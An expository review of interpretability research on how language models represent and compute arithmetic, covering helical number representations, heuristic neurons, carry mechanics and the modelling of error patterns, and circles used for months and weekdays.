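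Eleven MLPs account for 95% of the effect of all the MLPs. A helix for $a+b$ fits the outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly well with each layer, and the effect of these MLPs is mostly indirect. From layer 19, the helix fits less well and the MLPs' direct effect grows. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that MLPs 14 to 18 build the answer's helix and MLPs 19 to 27 read it out.

This may also help explain the role of attention in GPT-2-XL. The late heads in GPT-J promote the right residues, but they get them from earlier MLPs. A researcher who studied only the logits could mistake such heads for the place where the addition happens.

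Kantamneni and Tegmark then went down to single neurons. They kept the 4,587 most influential ones, about 1% of the total, and fixed all the others at their average values. The model still solved 80% of the problems. For each of these neurons, they fitted the input it receives with the formula

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t\,\in\,\{a,\,b,\,a+b\}}\Big[c_t\,t + \sum_{T\,\in\,\{2,5,10,100\}} c_{T,t}\cos\tfrac{2\pi(t-d_{T,t})}{T}\Big].$$

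The formula has terms for the size of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ and for their positions on the four circles. The constants $c$ set the strength of each term, and $d$ sets where each wave peaks. Replacing the neurons' true inputs with the fitted ones preserved about 75% of their performance. The terms for $a$ and $b$ dominate in MLPs 14 to 18, and the terms for $a+b$ dominate from layer 19, which agrees with the roles found from the outputs.

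This picture also fits GPT-J's tendency to be off by exactly 10. If the four circles had equal weight in the final scores for 37 + 28, the correct answer, 65, would score 4, while 55 and 75 would score 3.81 and 66 would score only 1.12. A small disturbance would therefore be far more likely to produce an error of 10 than an error of 1. The most common dominant period in GPT-J's logits is indeed 10. The logits also tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers are more often 10 too low than 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered faulty carrying as an alternative explanation for the errors of 10, but the units digits added up to more than 10 no more often in these errors than in others.

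Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles because a line isn't precise enough for addition. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99, with an $R^2$ of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of the sums below 100, whereas the model gets more than 80% right. An $R^2$ of 0.997 over this range leaves a typical error of about 1.6 for each number, and an exact sum requires an error below 0.5. The test doesn't rule out a more accurate line in later layers, but it does show why circles are useful, since small errors do little harm on a circle where neighbouring last digits are far apart.

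### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) came to a very different conclusion, partly from the same models. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and argue that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules held in separate neurons, rather than a general method. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats this view and the Clock as opposing explanations.

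As in GPT-J, attention carries the numbers to the last position and MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for each of the four arithmetic operations. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active and found one in layer 24 that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. No such neuron can determine the answer by itself, but small contributions from many of them can add up to it.

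Researchers sorted the neurons into types, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists as range (a number or result lies in some interval), modulo (it has a certain residue), digit pattern, identical operands, and a type that promotes a small set of division results. A neuron counted as a type if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the prompts described by that type's rule. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons fitted at least one type.

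Two experiments tested whether the neurons have the effects their labels imply. In the first, switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts covered by their rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less. In the second, switching off the neurons whose rules apply to a particular prompt hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

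The explanation of the model's mistakes is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail when too few rules apply, but the problems it got wrong had more neurons whose rules applied than the problems it got right. The neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly smaller on the problems it got wrong. With only 50 problems of each kind, this is limited evidence about why the rules fail.

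### Rivals or parts?

A neuron that takes a helix as input and activates only above some threshold would look like one of these heuristics. Suppose its input is a wave of period 10 that peaks when $a+b$ ends in 5. If its threshold is high, the neuron is active only for sums ending in 5, which makes it a modulo heuristic. If its input is instead a wave of period 100 that peaks at 65, a threshold of 0.59 makes it active for sums from 50 to 80, which makes it a range heuristic. Enough neurons of both types together pick out one answer, much as the approximation and classification layers do in GPT-2-XL.

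The switching-off experiments therefore can't show which of the two accounts is right. Switching off a neuron tuned to sums ending in 5 will hurt those sums most even if the neuron is part of a Clock.

Nikankin and colleagues consider the periodic components only part of a more complex mechanism. Their view has some support for operations other than addition, where the helix is a poorer description of what the model uses. For addition, the two accounts differ on whether the neurons share an intermediate result. In the Clock, earlier layers build one helix for $a+b$, and the later neurons all read it. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron could respond to its own combinations of $a$ and $b$ without any such helix. GPT-J's behaviour when patched with a helix for $a+b$ favours a shared result, at least in that model.

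A range neuron that reads only the wave of period 100 should respond to two bands of sums, 50 to 80 and 150 to 180. If it responds to only one band, it must also use the magnitude direction or something else that distinguishes 65 from 165.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be small pieces of digit-by-digit circuits rather than an alternative to them. For example, it describes a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999, as a range heuristic would. The paper places this neuron in a circuit for the hundreds digit, where it detects a 9. The paper calls these results preliminary, and they come from a small number of neurons examined by eye.

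### Does a helix for the answer show rotation?

A helix fitted to $a+b$ describes the result of the calculation, not how the model reached it. A network that had memorised all 10,000 sums and stored each answer as the model's usual vector for that number would have a helix for $a+b$ at the last token. Patching in a fitted helix would work well in that network, even though nothing had rotated. The Pizza algorithm could also produce the same helix.

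Pure memorisation is unlikely in GPT-J, because the change from layer to layer is gradual and some neurons respond to $a$ and $b$ separately before others respond to the sum. But Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know how the MLPs turn two helices into one. They suspect the MLPs use the trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate that calculation, and they say Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate it in their small network either. They also think the Clock may be only one of several methods a model uses together.

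The difference $a-b$ would be a good place to look for the missing step, because a product of cosines contains it:

$$\cos x\cos y = \tfrac12\cos(x-y) + \tfrac12\cos(x+y).$$

In the Clock, subtracting $\sin x\sin y$ cancels the term that depends on the difference $x-y$, but in the Pizza the difference still affects the strength of the result. For example, 37 + 22 and 30 + 29 both equal 59, but 37 and 22 are opposite each other on the circle of period 10, while 30 and 29 are neighbours. A Clock would produce an equally strong component of period 10 for both sums, whereas a Pizza would produce none for 37 + 22. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for neurons has no terms in $a-b$, so their fits can't show whether the strength depends on the difference.

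Rotating one circle directly would be a more direct test. If the model adds by rotation, turning only the period-10 component of 37 by 36 degrees should turn the same component of the answer by 36 degrees, whatever the second number is. Turning it by 18 degrees would be more informative, because no whole number lies there. A model that adds angles should produce an answer halfway between two last digits, whereas a lookup table has no entry for that point. The published patches for GPT-J always inserted the vector of a whole number, so they do not settle whether the model adds angles.

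The evidence for the Clock is weakest in Llama-3.1-8B, which is by far the best of the three models at addition. A helix for $a+b$ fits its last-token vectors less well than those of GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of their input together, favour other methods. This explanation is slightly odd, because the Clock needs products, which GPT-J's simpler MLPs have to approximate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, have since found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama that fall into separate clusters, each computing the sum for a different period. Although any one of these neurons could be mistaken for a heuristic, the clusters look more like parts of a calculation on circles.

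## How do circles and magnitude together determine a whole number?

A model has to combine several circles and a rough size into one answer, whether or not it adds by rotating the circles. Suppose it estimates a sum as 63, give or take 4. The answer could then be any whole number from 59 to 67. If the circles also give a last digit of 5, only 65 is left. The last digit alone would have left 5, 15, 25 and so on.

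### A rough size and an exact last digit

Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so the answer is the one nearest to the estimate. If the estimate is $m$ and the last digit is $r$, the answer is

$$n = r + 10\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{m-r}{10}\right).$$

With $m = 63$ and $r = 5$, the fraction is 5.8, which rounds to 6 and gives 65. With $m = 59$, the fraction is 5.4, which rounds to 5 and gives 55. An estimate that is off by less than 5 therefore still gives the right answer, while one that is off by between 5 and 15 gives an answer that is wrong by exactly 10. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 and the last digit of 6 + 9 are enough to give 95.

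This fits the errors of 10 in GPT-J and GPT-2-XL.

An exact last digit can correct a rough estimate. The straight line that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's vectors gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums. Its typical error was about 1.6 per number, so if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimated sum would be within 5 of the truth about 97% of the time. In those cases, the last digit would be enough to recover the exact sum.

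A circle of period 100 can supply the rough size for numbers below 100, and it only has to be accurate to within 5 numbers, or 18 degrees. The circle of period 10 has the same tolerance, since neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on it. A circle of period 1,000 could extend the scheme to numbers below 1,000, because the ten numbers that share their last two digits are also spaced 36 degrees apart on it. Three circles, each accurate to within 18 degrees, can therefore determine any whole number below 1,000. The circle of period 1,000 alone would have to be accurate to within 0.18 degrees.

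### Two smaller circles for the last digit

The last digit can itself come from two smaller circles. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number's residues mod 2 and mod 5 determine its residue mod 10, and a short formula recovers it:

$$n \bmod 10 = \big(5\,(n \bmod 2) + 6\,(n \bmod 5)\big) \bmod 10.$$

The formula works because 5 leaves remainders of 1 and 0 when divided by 2 and 5, while 6 leaves remainders of 0 and 1. For 36 + 59, the sum is odd and the residues mod 5 are 1 and 4, which add up to 0 mod 5, so the formula gives 5 + 0 = 5. Z/10 thus has the same structure as the product of Z/2 and Z/5.

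If a model stores a digit's residues mod 2 and mod 5 separately, it can get one right and the other wrong. A digit with the right parity but the wrong residue mod 5 would be off by an even amount. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found this pattern in some small language models given 16,991 multiplication problems. Of the 3,542 wrong tens digits from Qwen3.5-2B, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. The figure was 69.5% for the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and at chance for Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B.

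Bolton and colleagues connect this to the periodic components of number representations. The connection is less direct than it seems, because a number's parity doesn't depend on its tens digit. 65 and 75 are both odd, but the tens digit is even in 65 and odd in 75. Qwen writes one digit per token, so the relevant component may belong to the next digit rather than the whole product.

### Why the tens digit needs a carry

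Unlike the last digit, the tens digit of a sum can't be found by adding the digits in its own place mod 10, because it also depends on the carry from the ones place. For example, adding 36 and 59 one place at a time mod 10 gives 8 and 5, but the sum is 95 because 6 + 9 carries a 1 into the tens place.

Pairs of digits added in this way form a group made of two copies of Z/10. It has 100 elements, as Z/100 does, but relabelling the elements can't turn one group into the other. Ten copies of any pair sum to (0, 0), whereas ten copies of 1 sum to 10 in Z/100. The Chinese remainder theorem can't split Z/100 into two copies of Z/10, because it requires two numbers with no common factor. It does split Z/100 into Z/4 and Z/25, so circles of periods 4 and 25 could add two-digit endings without carrying. Neither residue is a digit, though, so a model would still have to convert the residues into digits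 before it could write the answer.

The missing correction is the carry. Let $c(a, b)$ be 1 when two digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The correct rule for two-digit numbers is

$$(a_2, a_1) + (b_2, b_1) = \big(a_2 + b_2 + c(a_1, b_1),\ a_1 + b_1\big),$$

where both places wrap around at 10. With this rule, the pairs behave exactly like Z/100. The carry is also why adding 1 turns a tens-digit circle only when the last digit is 9.

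The period-10 circle can't supply the carry, because it puts both 7 + 8 and 2 + 3 at 5. The carry is the difference between adding sizes and adding residues:

$$c(a,b) = \frac{(a+b) - \big((a+b) \bmod 10\big)}{10}.$$

The carry is (15 − 5)/10 = 1 for 7 and 8 and (5 − 5)/10 = 0 for 2 and 3, although both sums end in 5. Adding column by column therefore requires some information about magnitude even within a single column.

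Not every carry rule would produce a group. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025), in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*, set out the condition that it must satisfy for any three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$:

$$c(x,y) + c(x+y,\,z) = c(y,z) + c(x,\,y+z).$$

The sums inside the brackets wrap around at 10. The condition means that the total carried is the same whichever two digits we add first. A function that satisfies it is called a cocycle, a term from the branch of algebra that studies how small groups combine into larger ones.

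When 2, 5 and 6 are added from the left, 2 + 5 = 7 carries nothing, and 7 + 6 = 13 carries 1. When they are added from the right, 5 + 6 = 11 carries 1 and leaves 1, and 2 + 1 = 3 carries nothing. The carry happens at a different step, but the total carry is 1 both ways because 13 contains one ten.

A rule that missed the carry whenever two digits added up to exactly 10 would break the condition. Under that rule, (5 + 5) + 1 would be 1, because the ten from 5 + 5 would disappear, but 5 + (5 + 1) would be 11.

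Repeating the construction with a third digit gives Z/1000, and a fourth gives Z/10000. The group is still cyclic for any fixed number of digits. All the whole numbers from 0 upward fit only if the number of digits is unlimited.

### Which carry rules can a network learn?

The usual carry rule is one of many that would work. Dawes and colleagues calculated that in base $b$, $b^{b-2}$ different carry rules make two-digit addition equivalent to ordinary addition, which gives 3 rules in base 3, 16 in base 4, 125 in base 5 and 100 million in base 10. Most carry different values for different pairs of digits. A few always carry the same value, which can be any number below the base that has no common factor with the base other than 1. For example, always carrying 2 in base 5 amounts to counting the digits in the order 0, 2, 4, 1, 3.

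They trained a separate small recurrent network on three-digit numbers for each rule in bases 3 to 5. Each network received one column at a time, starting with the units, and had to produce that column's digit before moving to the next. Networks trained on rules that always carry one value did best, with nearly perfect accuracy on six-digit numbers and high accuracy up to ten digits. Those trained on a small group of simple rules that carry several values also did well, and the rest did much worse.

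Many of the hard rules satisfy the condition for two-digit numbers but not for longer ones. In base 4, one of them gives 322 or 022 for 1 + 2 + 3, depending on which two numbers the network adds first. Across all the rules, the share of triples whose sum did not depend on this order had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the network's best accuracy on six-digit numbers.

Carrying 1 had no special advantage when the digits had arbitrary codes, but it gained one in base 5 when the researchers arranged the codes in a circle, with similar codes for neighbouring digits. The network learned to carry 1 or 4 faster than 2 or 3 when the digits were in their natural order, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and slower when the order was 0, 2, 4, 1, 3. Carrying 4 works as well as carrying 1 because counting in fours goes round the same circle backwards. Arranging the digits in a circle in their natural order thus makes the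 ordinary carry easier to learn, at least for these networks, which are far smaller than any language model and were given inputs with the columns already lined up.

### Errors at the edge of a carry

Language models usually write a number from the left, so they need the carry into each column before they have written the digits to its right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied the consequences in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they calculated a "carry potential", which is the total of all the columns to its right divided by the column's place value. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole-number part, 1.

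They proposed that the model estimates this potential with some noise and rounds the estimate down. Errors should then be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare halfway between. As predicted, the measured error rate rose sharply near 1 and 2 and was lowest near 1.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 gave the best fit and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. With this much noise, the model would estimate a potential of 1.95 as 2 or more about 16% of the time. About 93% of the wrong digits were off by one.

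The fitted noise rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five. For sums of three, it was 0.07 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.05 in Qwen3-8B, although Qwen added twelve-digit numbers.

The shape of an error curve is indirect evidence about what happens inside the model, so Wen and colleagues also changed its final-layer vectors directly. They pushed these vectors along the line between two typical vectors that had the same column sum but different carries. A large enough push changed the digit the model wrote, and vectors from cases near a whole number needed a smaller push than the rest. Wen and colleagues illustrated this with only four examples.

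In a second test, separate probes read from the model's vector the two quantities that determine each digit, the column's own sum and the carry potential. A program then combined them to correct digits that didn't match. This got 86.7% of digits right. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so errors in the carry limited accuracy more than errors in the column sum.

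The first decimal of the potential is also the next digit of the answer. In the example, the potential is 1.51, and the digit after the 6 in the answer, 651, is 5. The next digit is therefore 9 when the potential is just below 2 and 0 when it is just above. On a circle of ten digits, 9 and 0 are 36 degrees apart, so a model that already had the next digit could easily tell 1.98 from 2.02. The errors suggest that Qwen3-4B often lacks that digit, or doesn't use it, when it writes the current one.

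In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in much larger models from 2025. They gave each model 100 sums of two random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell with length in every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. They define a close carry error as carrying when a column, including any carry into it, adds up to 9, or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. For sums of two numbers, these are the columns where the carry potential lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

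The other common mistake was misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more places. Together, the two kinds accounted for 87.9% of the errors from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% from GPT-5 and 92.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, but misalignment was more common in the other two. The digits in a misaligned sum can all be right but have the wrong powers of ten, so a circle for a single digit could not prevent this failure of magnitude. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is when its tokenizer splits a number into equal groups.

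Bie and colleagues also asked whether close carry errors depend on one another. If a model fails at each close carry independently with probability $p$, it handles $n$ of them correctly with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a 2% failure rate, it has a 74% chance of handling 15 correctly. On sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, this rule often predicted fairly well where the first carry error would occur. The rule fit Gemma 3 27B best. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

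The noise account does not extend to multiplication. When Bolton and colleagues fitted it to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, it predicted the error rate worse than a flat line. In multiplication, a column collects several products, so its potential can reach 17. The model's wrong answers were still usually about the right size, off by only 1.1% on average.

### Can circles replace the magnitude direction?

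Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix has a line as well as circles, but removing the line from the fit did little harm for numbers below 100. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) builds number embeddings with no line. Each number gets one circle of period 10, one of period 100, one of period 1,000 and so on, with two coordinates per circle. The number 365 is therefore at positions 5, 65 and 365 on the first three circles. For decimals, the scheme adds circles of period 1, 0.1 and so on.

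Each whole number is a single token. To read an answer, the researchers take two coordinates of the model's final vector for each digit and pick the nearest of ten points on a circle. The network therefore has to convert the whole value's positions on circles of growing period into positions on a separate circle for each digit, including any carries.

Models with the Llama-3.2-1B architecture, trained from random weights with these embeddings, reached 100% accuracy on six-digit addition and five-digit subtraction. On sums of six-digit decimals, such as 123.456, a model with about 38 million parameters reached 99% after 6,400 training examples, while models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600, 64 times as many.

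Adding circles based on periods 2 and 5 did not change accuracy on addition, which was already 100%. Using period 5 instead of 10 reduced accuracy on whole-number addition to 1.55%, and using period 7 reduced it to 0.02%. Zhou and colleagues explain that with period 5 the model can't distinguish digits such as 2 and 7. They suggest that language models learn periods 2 and 5 as well as 10 because the extra circles make the code more robust.

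So a network can add exactly without a separate magnitude direction, provided the numbers stay within a fixed range. The embeddings still encode size. If the longest circle has a period of one million, no six-digit number goes all the way round it, so position along that circle tracks size much as position along a line would. The exception is at the ends of the range, where 999,999 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but far apart on a line.

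In the reverse experiment, with magnitude and no circles, the researchers compared their embeddings with xVal, an earlier method that represents a number by the size of a vector's entries. xVal got only 0.44% of the decimal sums right. This is a harsh test of magnitude, because the researchers round xVal's continuous predictions, so an answer with three decimal places must be accurate to within 0.0005. Transformers also rescale their vectors between layers, which can blur differences in size.

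A code that stored each digit as a plain number, with 567 as [5, 6, 7], reached 99.3% on the same decimal sums. Most of the improvement over xVal therefore comes from separating the digits, and the circles add the last fraction of a percent. Circles also sped up learning, since embeddings built from them did better after 6 passes through the data than the plain digits did after 100.

### Longer numbers than in training

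In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested whether a good code for numbers is enough for a model to add numbers longer than any it has trained on. They see this as an instance of a philosophical problem about rules, since no finite set of sums settles how a rule should continue. Their number encoder combines circles whose periods are powers of ten, up to $10^{12}$, with a separate component computed from the logarithm of the number's size.

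In GPT-2 and other small models, they replaced each number's text with the encoder's vector, and a new decoder wrote the answer starting with the units digit. In larger models, they added the vector to the ordinary token embeddings and trained the model to represent features such as carries. The table gives the share of sums with every digit correct.

| Model with encoder | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
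|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

The encoder helped a great deal at first. Without it, Qwen3-0.6B answered 76.12% of sums correctly at the trained lengths and none beyond them. But with three or four extra digits, every model failed on most sums.

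The encoder's range may be part of the problem for the three larger models. Numbers of 15 digits or more go round even its longest circle many times, so their leading digits have to come from the text or from the rough size. The range does not explain GPT-2's problem, because numbers of nine or ten digits fit within it.

GPT-2 probably failed because its training covered only a tiny part of the longer circles. Numbers below one million move a point on the circle of period one billion by at most 0.36 degrees, but adding nine-digit numbers requires the network to read positions all the way around that circle. The formula for the circles extends to numbers of any length, but the weights that use the circles don't automatically work for longer numbers. The recurrent networks of Dawes and colleagues avoided this problem because they applied the same weights to every column, so they didn't have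 to learn anything new to handle a tenth column.

Barman and colleagues also trained probes on Llama-3.2-1B's vector at the position where it starts its answer, using sums of numbers from 0 to 999. After ordinary training on addition, a probe could read the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of the time, barely above chance. With the encoder and its extra training, accuracy rose to 84.8%. Probes for the sum's residues mod 2 and mod 5 reached 100.0% and 95.8%. These two residues determine the last digit, by the Chinese remainder theorem, so combining them would give the correct digit 95.8% of the time. The last-digit probe therefore understates what the vector contains.

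The probe for the last two digits reached only 9.6% accuracy, but the vector may still contain the tens digit. The probe had to place the sum within 1.8 degrees on a circle of period 100, whereas a model that also has the last digit only needs to place it within 18 degrees. The probe can therefore fail even when the vector contains enough information for the right answer. However, the models' collapse on longer sums shows that readable residues don't guarantee a general method.

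When the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training, Qwen3-0.6B got 34.20% of sums right with labels showing each digit's column and no number encoder, compared with 10.35% with the encoder. This fits the misalignment errors in larger models, since the labels help to line up the columns, though they don't supply the carries.

In a further experiment, the researchers switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode, gave it a procedure for adding column by column, and asked it to write down every intermediate step. It removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps, but its new carry was right in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same value. It still gave the correct sum in 594 of 1,000 problems. The sum matched the result of its written steps in only 28 of those 594, so it must have found nearly all its correct answers in some other way.

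## Are months and weekdays, which do wrap around, computed on their own circles?

Cyclic groups fit months and weekdays exactly, but fit the whole numbers only in part. Months repeat every twelve and weekdays every seven, so they behave like Z/12 and Z/7. A model could therefore find the month six months after August by rotation alone. On a circle of twelve months, August is at 240 degrees. Adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees, which is a full circle plus 60 degrees, the position of February.

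The model could also treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. Both methods give the right answer, because taking remainders mod 12 before or after adding leads to the same month. They differ in the intermediate step, where ordinary addition produces a 14 that is distinct from 2. On a circle of twelve months, 2 and 14 are the same point.

### Circles for days and months

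In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break each activation into a few directions from a large learned set, and looked for groups of similar directions. In some groups, the days or months lay around a circle in calendar order, as one would expect from the symmetry of their co-occurrence in text.

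They then tested whether models use such circles to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having them isn't enough to do the task.

Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the vector at the word "Monday". They moved the vector's position on the circle to that of another day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this intervention changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt. When they tried other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

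The experiment supports the claim that later layers can use the circle to identify the day named in the question. It doesn't establish the broader conclusion of Engels and colleagues, that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. A model that read the day from the angle, converted it to a number and added in base 10 would respond to the intervention in the same way.

An earlier study gave a hint that months share periods with numbers. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) examined an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". The study found ten directions, one for each last digit, and the direction for 2 was present in "2", "32", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained to predict the last digit of numerals also gave the last digit of the item's position in its sequence for 94 of 102 other words and letters.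 Subtracting one digit's direction and adding another's could change the month, but only in about half of the cases where the new digit was larger, and the method failed for weekdays.

### The sum before the month

Feucht and colleagues looked for an intermediate stage of the calculation in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it to add an amount of time, or offset, of up to two full cycles to a month, a weekday or an hour on a 24-hour clock. For offsets of up to one cycle, it answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. Over the full range of offsets, accuracy was only 65% to 71%.

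The errors depend on how often the answer wraps around. The table groups the questions by the ordinary sum, counting January and Monday as 1 and midnight as 0.

| Size of the sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100.0% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| One to two cycles | 68.1% | 87.8% | 81.1% |
| Two to three cycles | 30.8% | 25.0% | 17.8% |

A model that rotated a circle of months would answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". The model is in fact less accurate when the answer falls past the end of the year, and long offsets explain only part of the decline. Among month questions with offsets of at most twelve, it answers all of those that stay within the same year correctly, but only about two thirds of the rest.

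To find where the calculation happens, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method trains a small subspace so that swapping only that part of the vector between two prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, putting the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. They searched separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer, using subspaces of at most 16 dimensions, always at the last token of the prompt.

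Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the month gave the predicted answer in 93.4% of test cases, and swapping the offset did so in 97.5%. Just after it, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer now worked in 85.2% of cases. Weekdays and hours showed the same change at the same layer, which strongly suggests that this MLP combines the two inputs.

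Probes recovered the months' and weekdays' own circles at the word for the month or day throughout the network, but at the last token they couldn't reliably recover the answer's circle until layers 22 to 25. This failure is weaker evidence than the swaps, because the probes searched only the five directions with the most variation and could have missed a smaller circle. Feucht and colleagues also didn't report searching for the starting month's circle at the last token, where the MLP would need it.

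Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues projected the vector from "6+8=" onto the two tasks' combined answer subspaces and inserted the result into an unrelated month question. When they did this at layer 18, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers month questions. For all three cyclic tasks, the model gave the expected answer at least 40% of the time.

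In the opposite direction, the researchers patched activations from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition, and the model tended to answer 14. Questions with the sums 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both have March as their answer and would share the same point on a circle of twelve months.

Patching also revealed correct sums behind wrong answers. For instance, the model answers "twenty months after October" incorrectly, but the patch can reveal that it had computed 30 and failed only at converting 30 to June. Feucht and colleagues report that the intervention recovered the correct sum 63% of the time "even for" month questions that the model answers incorrectly. It is unclear whether the 63% covers only those questions or all month questions. Elsewhere they report a success rate of over 60% for month questions in general, counting answers exactly 100 too high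 as successes.

### The echo at 114

Those answers are part of a pattern that Feucht and colleagues call an echo. When they patched from "six months after August" into an addition, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose, and 114 was sometimes the more probable of the two.

Circles of the right periods would produce an echo at this distance. Probes trained on additions recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 at layer 18. All of these divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a position on every circle, as 37 and 137 do on the ideal helix. Numbers less than 100 apart still differ on at least one circle. For example, 14 and 34 differ on the circles of period 50 and 100, and 14 and 64 differ on those of period 20 and 100.

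A magnitude direction would separate 14 from 114, so the echo suggests that the patched vector contains little of that direction, or that later layers largely ignore it. Feucht and colleagues explain that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit because sums in the cyclic tasks never reach 100. If sums did reach 100, the ambiguity would matter, because 114 corresponds to June and 14 to February.

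### Steering with probes for addition

If the model computes months on the circles it uses for numbers, changing a vector's position on those circles should change the month it gives. Feucht and colleagues tested this with probes trained only on addition. In "four months after March", for example, the sum is 4 + 3 = 7. They moved the vector to the position for 6 on each circle, which should change the answer from July to June. They used the circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 for months, and only those with periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays.

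The output followed the chosen sum in all the tasks when averaged over many prompts, but results for single prompts were much less consistent. For example, steering worked for most targets with "seven months after January" but largely failed with "three months after January".

The researchers also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. This puts the vectors far outside the model's normal range, so the experiment shows that these directions can control the answer, but not that they do so at their normal strength. For this reason, the researchers' plain-language account, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the evidence "compelling, but incomplete".

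In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, independent researcher Yudin (2026) repeated the steering and found that a factor of 5 worked better than 10. With 5, the intended answer ranked first in 65% of weekday cases, up from 45%, and in 79% of month cases, up from 66%.

Yudin also tried removing the circles by deleting the twelve probe directions (a sine and a cosine for each of six periods) at layer 18. This lowered weekday accuracy only from 69% to 67%, which would mean that the model has other copies of the information. But in a second experiment, deleting twelve newly trained directions at the same layer lowered accuracy to about 25%. Yudin doesn't explain the difference, so we can conclude little from these results about how much the model depends on any one set of circles.

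### Twenty-eight shared neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that do the adding. They selected neurons in layer 18's MLP whose output lies largely within the answer subspace, using a cut-off they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons for addition (about 0.2% of the layer), 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of the month, weekday and hour neurons, except one hour neuron, were also among the 28 addition neurons.

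The next table shows accuracy when the researchers switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP. The cyclic questions have offsets of up to one cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
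| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to all four tasks. Accuracy without them stays well above chance, so the model has other ways to reach an answer. With only the 28 neurons left on, most of the extra addition errors came from sums of two large numbers, so the cut-off probably excluded some neurons with long periods.

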